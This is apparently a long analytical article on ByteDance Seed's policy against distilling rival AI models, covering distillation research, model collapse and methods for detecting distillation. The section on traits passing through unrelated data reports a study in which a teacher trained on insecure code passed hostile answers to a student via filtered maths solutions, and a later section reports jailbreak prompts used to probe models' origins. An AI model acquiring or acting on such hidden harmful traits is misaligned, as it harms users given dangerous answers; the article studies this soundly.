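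A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, was smaller than the student and trained on less data, but it still improved the student's average result on 15 tests by 1.3% over ordinary training. A teacher the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved it by 4.3%. The largest teacher, with 8 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens, improved it by only 2.8%.

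The smallest of these gains may be due to chance. The student scored about 40% without a teacher, so a 1.3% gain is about half a percentage point. When Lu and Liu trained two models of the same size on the same amount of text with different random seeds, their scores differed by up to 0.7 points. The researchers also chose the best of six weightings for each teacher, which tends to make gains look larger. The 4.3% gain, about 1.7 points, is more convincing.

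In post-training, too, a student model has outscored its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned mathematics from a small specialist and was then tested on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. Its score rose from 38.9 to 56.5, above the specialist's 51.8. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student reached 54.4. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the student's 4.7-point lead over the specialist is about nine questions.

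In theory, a student that only imitates its teacher faces a ceiling. In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted, a student with unlimited size and data ends up with exactly its teacher's loss. Developers avoid this ceiling by adding information that the teacher did not supply. For example, if a teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student trains on a set that is better than the teacher's average. Real text and reinforcement learning can add further information.

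The idea that a teacher model limits how good its student can get is therefore a weaker argument for Seed's rule than Zhu's point about lost experience, because surpassing the teacher requires data, checks and rewards that a company has to develop itself.

### Model collapse

高允毅 also compares training on model output to inbreeding, in which defects build up over generations. The comparison comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

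Later models increasingly produced text to which the original model assigned high probability, but they also made errors that the original would never have made. Rare material disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. If a fact appears in one passage out of 10,000 and a model writes 10,000 passages, the chance that none of them contains the fact is $(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. If the fact is missing, the next model cannot learn it. Performance fell only slightly when the training data for every generation included a random 10% of the original text.

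Developers rarely use generated text as indiscriminately as the 2024 experiment did, and later work tested mixtures. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared natural web text with two kinds of synthetic text, rephrased web pages and newly written "textbooks", in a single round of training. Models learned faster when about one-third of the mixture was rephrased text and the rest was natural. Mixtures with the textbooks showed some of the decline that the theory of collapse predicts, so the kind of synthetic text matters as well as the amount.

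*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) notes that predictions of the effect of such mixtures often overlook rare knowledge. Distillation risks losing this knowledge, since even an excellent model tends to give the most common answer. 高允毅 makes a stronger claim, citing Meta researchers, that one synthetic example in a thousand is enough to trigger collapse. This probably doesn't apply much to commercial models, since the leading American laboratories are doing well even though, by Zhu's estimate, at least half of their pre-training data is synthetic.

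Neither the *Nature* experiment nor the work on mixtures settles what happens when the teacher is much stronger than the student. In the *Nature* experiment, each teacher was an earlier version of the same small model, so it had nothing to add to the original text. A stronger teacher can solve problems that the student cannot, and a developer can discard its wrong answers. The studies of mixtures used models to rewrite text or write lessons, which differs from collecting a frontier model's solutions to hard problems.

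The collapse argument also does not support Seed's distinction between rivals' models and its own. A company that repeatedly trains on its own models' output comes closer to the *Nature* experiment than one that distills a better rival once. Seed would need real text, careful filtering and varied synthetic data whichever teacher model it used.

### Whether distilled data hides weak pre-training

Zhu mainly argued that distilled data makes it hard to judge how good the pre-training was. No published study appears to test this directly. Such a test would require post-training models from at least two pre-training recipes, each with and without a stronger model's outputs, and checking whether those outputs shrink the difference between the models. DeepSeek's comparison used only one base model, so it shows how much distillation raises a score but not whether it hides differences in pre-training.

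*Puro-2B* (2026) describes the effect of pre-training choices on a fine-tuned model as a "natural but underexplored question" and gives two reasons why there is so little evidence. Developers seldom publish the full recipe behind a model, so outsiders cannot change one part of it and retrain. Small models are cheaper to train but may be too weak to give stable results after post-training.

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) is the closest test. It pre-trained models with different amounts and kinds of reasoning data, then gave them all the same fine-tuning, and the differences between the models remained. One model whose pre-training included extra high-quality data was only slightly better than another before fine-tuning, but scored 4.25% higher afterward. In that case, post-training revealed a difference that earlier tests had mostly missed, the opposite of what Zhu predicted.

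The researchers also doubled the fine-tuning data for the model without reasoning data to see whether it could catch up. Its average score rose by 7.39%, but it still trailed the weakest of the other models by 3.32%, and they concluded that it could not. But if both figures are percentage points on the same scale, the extra data closed more than two-thirds of that gap, and a team that compared only the final scores would see much less of the difference in pre-training. The result shows that post-training can make up for much of that difference, but it does not prove Zhu right, because only one model received the extra data.

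Other studies compare existing base models. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on many datasets, Qwen3-8B stayed ahead of Qwen2.5-7B, which generally stayed ahead of Llama3.1-8B. But results in mathematics and coding varied widely with the dataset, especially for Llama, and good data could make a weak base model competitive. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) ranked three Qwen models before reinforcement learning on medical questions and found broadly the same order afterwards, though a random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six.

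These base models differ far more than two versions of one company's recipe usually do, so the difference between them can survive post-training. Seed's researchers would often be comparing models with smaller differences, which can disappear in the noise. In DeepSeek's experiment, distillation closed between 43% and 78% of the distance to the teacher, which suggests that the 80% assumed in the earlier invented example was somewhat high but not unreasonable. If distillation closed the same fraction of that distance for two base models, a six-point difference between them would shrink to between about 1.3 and 3.4 points.

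The amount of distilled data matters too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was pre-trained only on error-free mathematics and could not learn to correct mistakes in a short post-training stage. Fine-tuning the whole model worked only if it lasted about as long as pre-training. A test of error correction would therefore still expose the weakness after a little distillation. But the few trillion distilled tokens in Zhu's example could amount to a second round of pre-training, long enough to supply the skills the first round failed to teach and hide that failure. Zhu's argument is more plausible for distillation on that scale than for a few hundred thousand examples.

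### Traits that pass through unrelated data

高允毅 argues that a student model also takes on its teacher's preferences, such as what counts as a good answer or when to refuse. This is plausible where the preferences are visible in the text. In the same article, 高允毅 claims that distillation forces a student to adopt its teacher's vocabulary, but this is false for a student trained on text.

Distillation can also pass on traits that are not apparent in the training data, as an experiment made public in 2025 showed. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the model without that instruction on those sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, this student model named the owl more than 60% of the time,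 up from 12%.

Students also picked up harmful behaviour in the same way. The researchers trained a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, which made it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. They then had the teacher solve school mathematics problems and removed every solution that was wrong or showed signs of bad behaviour. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave harmful answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

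The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, or two that behaved almost identically. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, but generally not between GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose teacher and student start from identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta\theta_T$. A student that takes a small step $\Delta\theta_S$ to imitate the teacher, on any data at all, satisfies:

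$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \ge 0$$

If the student and teacher start with the same parameters, the student never moves against the teacher's change and almost always moves at least partly in the same direction, even if the data is unrelated to that change. This guarantee does not cover models with different starting parameters.

Seed's models presumably have different base models from Claude and Kimi K3, so the risk of passing on unwanted traits through harmless-looking data is not much of a reason to avoid distilling those two. The risk matters more for self-distillation. If Seed merged specialists from one base model, as DeepSeek did for V4, an unwanted trait in one specialist might reach the final model this way. Filtering the text might not remove the trait, so Seed would also need to test each teacher and record which one produced each dataset.

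## Whether outsiders can check that a model was not distilled

A student model can pick up its teacher's name and phrasing along with its abilities, so researchers look for these traces in finished models by asking a model who made it, comparing its wording with other models', or measuring how much probability it assigns to another model's text. These methods are better at detecting distillation than at ruling it out. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Seed 2.1, the version in use when Zhang spoke to the team in July.

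### Asking a model who made it

A researcher can ask a model short questions such as "Who are you?" in several languages and count the answers that name another developer. A model trained on many answers in which Claude introduces itself may also say that it is Claude.

*Data Explorer* from ZenMux, a company that resells access to models, covers 48 models in ten languages. Four of the models are versions of Seed 2.0.

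| Model | Named its own developer | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 100% | None |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 100% | None |
| Seed 2.0 Mini | 99.5% | OpenAI, 0.1% |
| Seed 2.0 Code | 54.9% | OpenAI, 28.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 100% | None |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4% | OpenAI, 77.1% |
| Tencent Hy3 preview | 32.2% | Anthropic, 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.5% | DeepSeek, 2.6% |

The result for Seed 2.0 Code is awkward for ByteDance, which has said since 2023 that it keeps GPT output out of its training data. The model also named Anthropic in 10.2% of its answers. But it identified itself correctly 97.3% of the time in simplified Chinese and only 10% of the time in French. ByteDance may have taught the model its name mostly in Chinese, so that in other languages it names the assistants its training text mentions most. This could happen without distillation, because programming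 text on the web often mentions OpenAI's API.

ByteDance's perfect scores are not strong evidence either, because services often add hidden instructions to a user's question, and these can include the model's name. An earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, left out ByteDance's Seed models because every available provider added such instructions. *Just Ask* (2026), which tested 41 models, lists ByteDance Seed among the sources of models that named OpenAI or Anthropic as their developer.

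Developers can also correct the name a model gives for itself without changing where its abilities came from. Kimi K2.5 often introduced itself as Claude, but K3.1 Pro never misnamed itself in ZenMux's test. That result shows that the later model gives the right name, not that Moonshot stopped using Claude's output. Microsoft's Phi-4, which was trained on GPT output, mostly named Microsoft when researchers tried to trick it into revealing another identity.

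False alarms are common too. *who do llms self identify as*, a 2026 survey of 190 models, found that about 60% gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. A single screenshot of a model giving a wrong name is therefore almost worthless as evidence of distillation. One reader of the earlier survey pointed out that models trained on text from before 2022 sometimes call themselves Siri or Alexa if they haven't been trained to give a particular name, presumably because those were the best-known assistants in their training data.

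In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), Li, Zhuang and colleagues found that seven of 27 models gave the wrong name for themselves, and they listed an early report of ByteDance's Seed calling itself GPT. They compared the models' outputs, found clear differences and attributed the wrong names to hallucination. Such differences are good evidence that a model is not a relabelled copy of another, but weaker evidence that it was not distilled, because a model can learn from some of a rival's answers and still write differently overall.

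### The January 2025 study of Doubao

ByteDance's best result from outside researchers is in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), in which Lee, Zhou and colleagues tested Doubao-Pro-32k, an older ByteDance model, in two ways.

They first used software to turn 50 starting prompts into jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's training, and asked each model about its origins. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Doubao and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no suspicious answers, while GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most. On the stricter of two main measures, about a quarter of the attempts on DeepSeek-V3 succeeded.

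A judge model then compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's for style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompts covered general reasoning, mathematics and user conversations.

| Model | Average similarity to GPT-4o | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Pro-32k | 3.720 | 4.125 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 4.114 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.045 | 4.125 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 4.130 |
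| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 4.342 |
| Earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.240 | 4.312 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Doubao, Claude and Gemini as exceptions. Doubao does differ from the other Chinese models on average, but hardly at all in mathematics, where correct solutions to the same problem tend to look alike whoever trained the model.

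The scores also lack a clear threshold for distillation. On the same mathematics prompts, a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 scored only 3.770 for similarity to R1. Doubao scored higher against GPT-4o, although nobody has shown that it was distilled from GPT-4o. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the reference models differ, but a model known to be distilled should not score lower than a supposedly independent one.

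The comparison also relied mainly on GPT-4o, which a model distilled from Claude need not resemble. The strict identity measure counted only false claims about OpenAI and Anthropic, so both tests could have missed distillation from Gemini or another Chinese model. Doubao again scored low when the researchers tried other reference models on smaller samples.

To check the similarity measure, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its score on the reasoning prompts rose from 3.554 to 4.222 over three passes. But they tested the model on the same data, where detecting distillation is much easier than it is from answers to new questions. The paper's table for user conversations repeats the reasoning results almost exactly, apparently by mistake. If the published average is right, Doubao's true score on conversations was about 3.41.

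Despite these problems, the study is modest evidence that ByteDance's 2023 rule against GPT output had some effect. It provides no evidence about Seed 2.1, or about whether Seed used newer teacher models after the debates that began in 2025.

### Comparing sentence patterns

A more careful method looks at grammar instead of words. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces each word with its part of speech, so "The soup is too salty" becomes determiner, noun, verb, adverb, adjective. It counts every run of three to five labels in the answers of several possible teachers, and discards the patterns that all the teachers use at similar rates.

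They then measure how far the suspected student's answers are from each teacher's profile. Some models write much like all the others, so the researchers compare each distance with the usual distances between the candidate teachers. They name a teacher only if its profile is clearly closer than the next closest.

The method correctly identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve public models that other developers had trained further after DeepSeek distilled them. In a separate test on 19 small student models per subject, it identified the teacher of 18 mathematics students and 15 conversation students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the method named no other model. An older method named the wrong teacher for 11 of the 19 mathematics students.

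There were no false alarms in 19 cases, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%, since $0.85^{19}$ is roughly 0.05. The students in these tests had at most 7 billion parameters, and the method became much less exact when the list included models closely related to the teacher. Further training can also erase traces of an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use."

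Anyone with access to ByteDance's API could try this on Seed 2.1, because the method needs only text. They would have to guess which rivals' models to include, though, and a result showing no sign of distillation would apply only to those models.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) places Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 closest in style to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models closest to a GPT model. Many recent models share a dense style, but these similarities remained after the researchers adjusted for it. The Kimi result fits the American allegation that Moonshot used Claude, but the models could also have learned similar habits from similar data.

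### Comparing probabilities

Researchers can learn more if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspected student with an earlier version of the same model. For an answer $y$ written by a possible teacher in response to prompt $x$, they calculate:

$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

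Here $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token of the earlier version and the student. A lower loss means that the model finds the text more probable. Suppose the earlier version has a loss of 0.90 on Claude's answers and 0.95 on GPT's, and the student has 0.60 and 0.85. The loss fell by 0.30 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT, which suggests that Claude was the teacher. Comparing the two versions matters because some text is easy for any model to predict. In the researchers' experiments, this comparison identified the right teacher for all 19 students, while the same loss measure without it failed completely for two of the three teachers.

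The researchers found it harder to tell whether any distillation had happened. When they set the detection threshold without examples from the true teacher and then removed that teacher from the list, they wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases.

The choice of earlier version can also hide distillation. Jang and colleagues tried this method on the twelve descendants of R1's students. On mathematics prompts, it identified R1 for all twelve when they compared each model with its version from before distillation, but for only three when they used the version from just after. If Seed 2.0 and 2.1 had both learned from the same rival, comparing them might show very little.

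Hidden reasoning also makes distillation harder to detect. When Rawat and colleagues used R1's final answers without its reasoning traces, their accuracy fell to zero. Closed American models usually hide or summarise their traces, so the method is weakest for the teacher models at the centre of the dispute. ByteDance's main models are closed too, so it is difficult for outsiders to get the probabilities they need. They could test Seed-OSS-36B, the small open-weight model, but the result would not apply to Seed 2.1.

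*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a developer made one model by modifying another. A company can distill a rival model's text into a model it built from scratch, so a negative result would not rule out distillation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) cautions that tests of model independence that rely on similar outputs are not always reliable.

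The owner of a teacher model could watermark its text by making the model slightly favor certain tokens, a pattern the owner can detect later. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained a student on 40,000 passages from a watermarked model and found the watermark in the student's own writing. Students of an unmarked teacher set off the detector slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time. An American company could look for its watermark in Seed's output, but only if it had marked its text before anyone collected it.

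### Why a trace does not prove intent

Apparent traces of another model can be misleading, as Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 shows. After its release in May 2026, developers who asked it in Chinese what it was sometimes got the answer "Qwen" or "DeepSeek". Several people reproduced this through the API without a system prompt, according to 胡说成理. In ZenMux's test, Opus 4.8 named Anthropic in 67.3% of its answers in simplified Chinese, compared with 100% in English.

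胡说成理 reports that most technical observers blamed Chinese web pages, many of which now contain text written by models. This explanation is more plausible than Anthropic secretly distilling Qwen, and DeepSeek gave a similar one for possible GPT-4 text in its own data. It is less convincing when a model consistently claims one identity in many languages. That pattern is stronger evidence that the model was trained on one rival's answers, though it does not show who put those answers in the training data.

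If 1% of the 12 trillion tokens used to train Seed-OSS-36B had been chatbot output picked up from the web, that would amount to 120 billion tokens. The American agencies accused six companies of extracting only "billions". Answers that a company collects with prompts it has chosen are much more useful per token than stray conversations from the web, but a test for traces might detect either.

A rival model's answers can also enter the training data through hired annotators who copy them from a chatbot, a worry behind ByteDance's 2023 review. Even a small number of copied answers may be detectable. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after it had trained on 32 examples. Those examples were the student's only new training data, so 32 copied answers among millions would be far harder to detect, but a few careless annotators could produce thousands.

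ByteDance also buys data under licence. A seller may have used a chatbot to write or tidy the material, or bought it from someone who did. Unless the seller keeps records, ByteDance receives only the finished text and has to rely on the seller's contractual promise and its own filters. Seed's managers could therefore enforce Zhang's rule in good faith and still train on some of a rival's output.

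A test could also miss deliberate distillation. A developer could collect a rival's answers and have its own model rewrite them before training. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would then identify the rival's model or the developer's own model as the teacher. If it identified the developer's own model, the distillation would look like the self-distillation that Seed allows.

### What verification would require

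An outside auditor would first need the text of Seed's policy, which ByteDance has not published. Without it, the auditor could not tell whether using a rival's model to grade answers breaks the rule, or how much text from rival models ByteDance tolerates when it gets into the training data by accident.

The most direct evidence would be records showing where each part of the training data came from, along with the contracts for purchased data and the instructions given to annotators. An auditor would also have to confirm that Seed trained on the data in those records. The auditor could, for example, repeat a short part of the training from one saved version of the model and check that the result matches the next saved version, apart from small differences caused by hardware.

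ByteDance's API logs could show whether staff had collected answers from closed models in bulk. The logs would be more convincing if OpenAI or Anthropic compared them with their own records, since ByteDance's logs would not cover personal accounts. For open-weight models, an auditor would need to see which models had run on ByteDance's servers and where their output went. Doubao Work complicates both checks because its customers legitimately send requests to rivals' models.

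A third party could also run the tests described above with better access than outsiders have now. ByteDance could provide token probabilities, remove hidden instructions and supply versions of Seed 2.1 from before and after each stage of post-training. The third party would then have a suitable earlier version for comparison, but it still would not have the hidden reasoning of closed teachers. If the tests found no signs of distillation, that would be good evidence against heavy recent distillation from the models tested.

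The published accounts of ByteDance's policy do not mention the company offering any of these. The company's 2023 similarity review and current API checks are internal, and it has not published results from either. Full access to the training data would expose how Seed chooses and filters it, which ByteDance has good commercial reasons to keep secret. Letting an outside laboratory test saved versions of the model under a confidentiality agreement would reveal much less.
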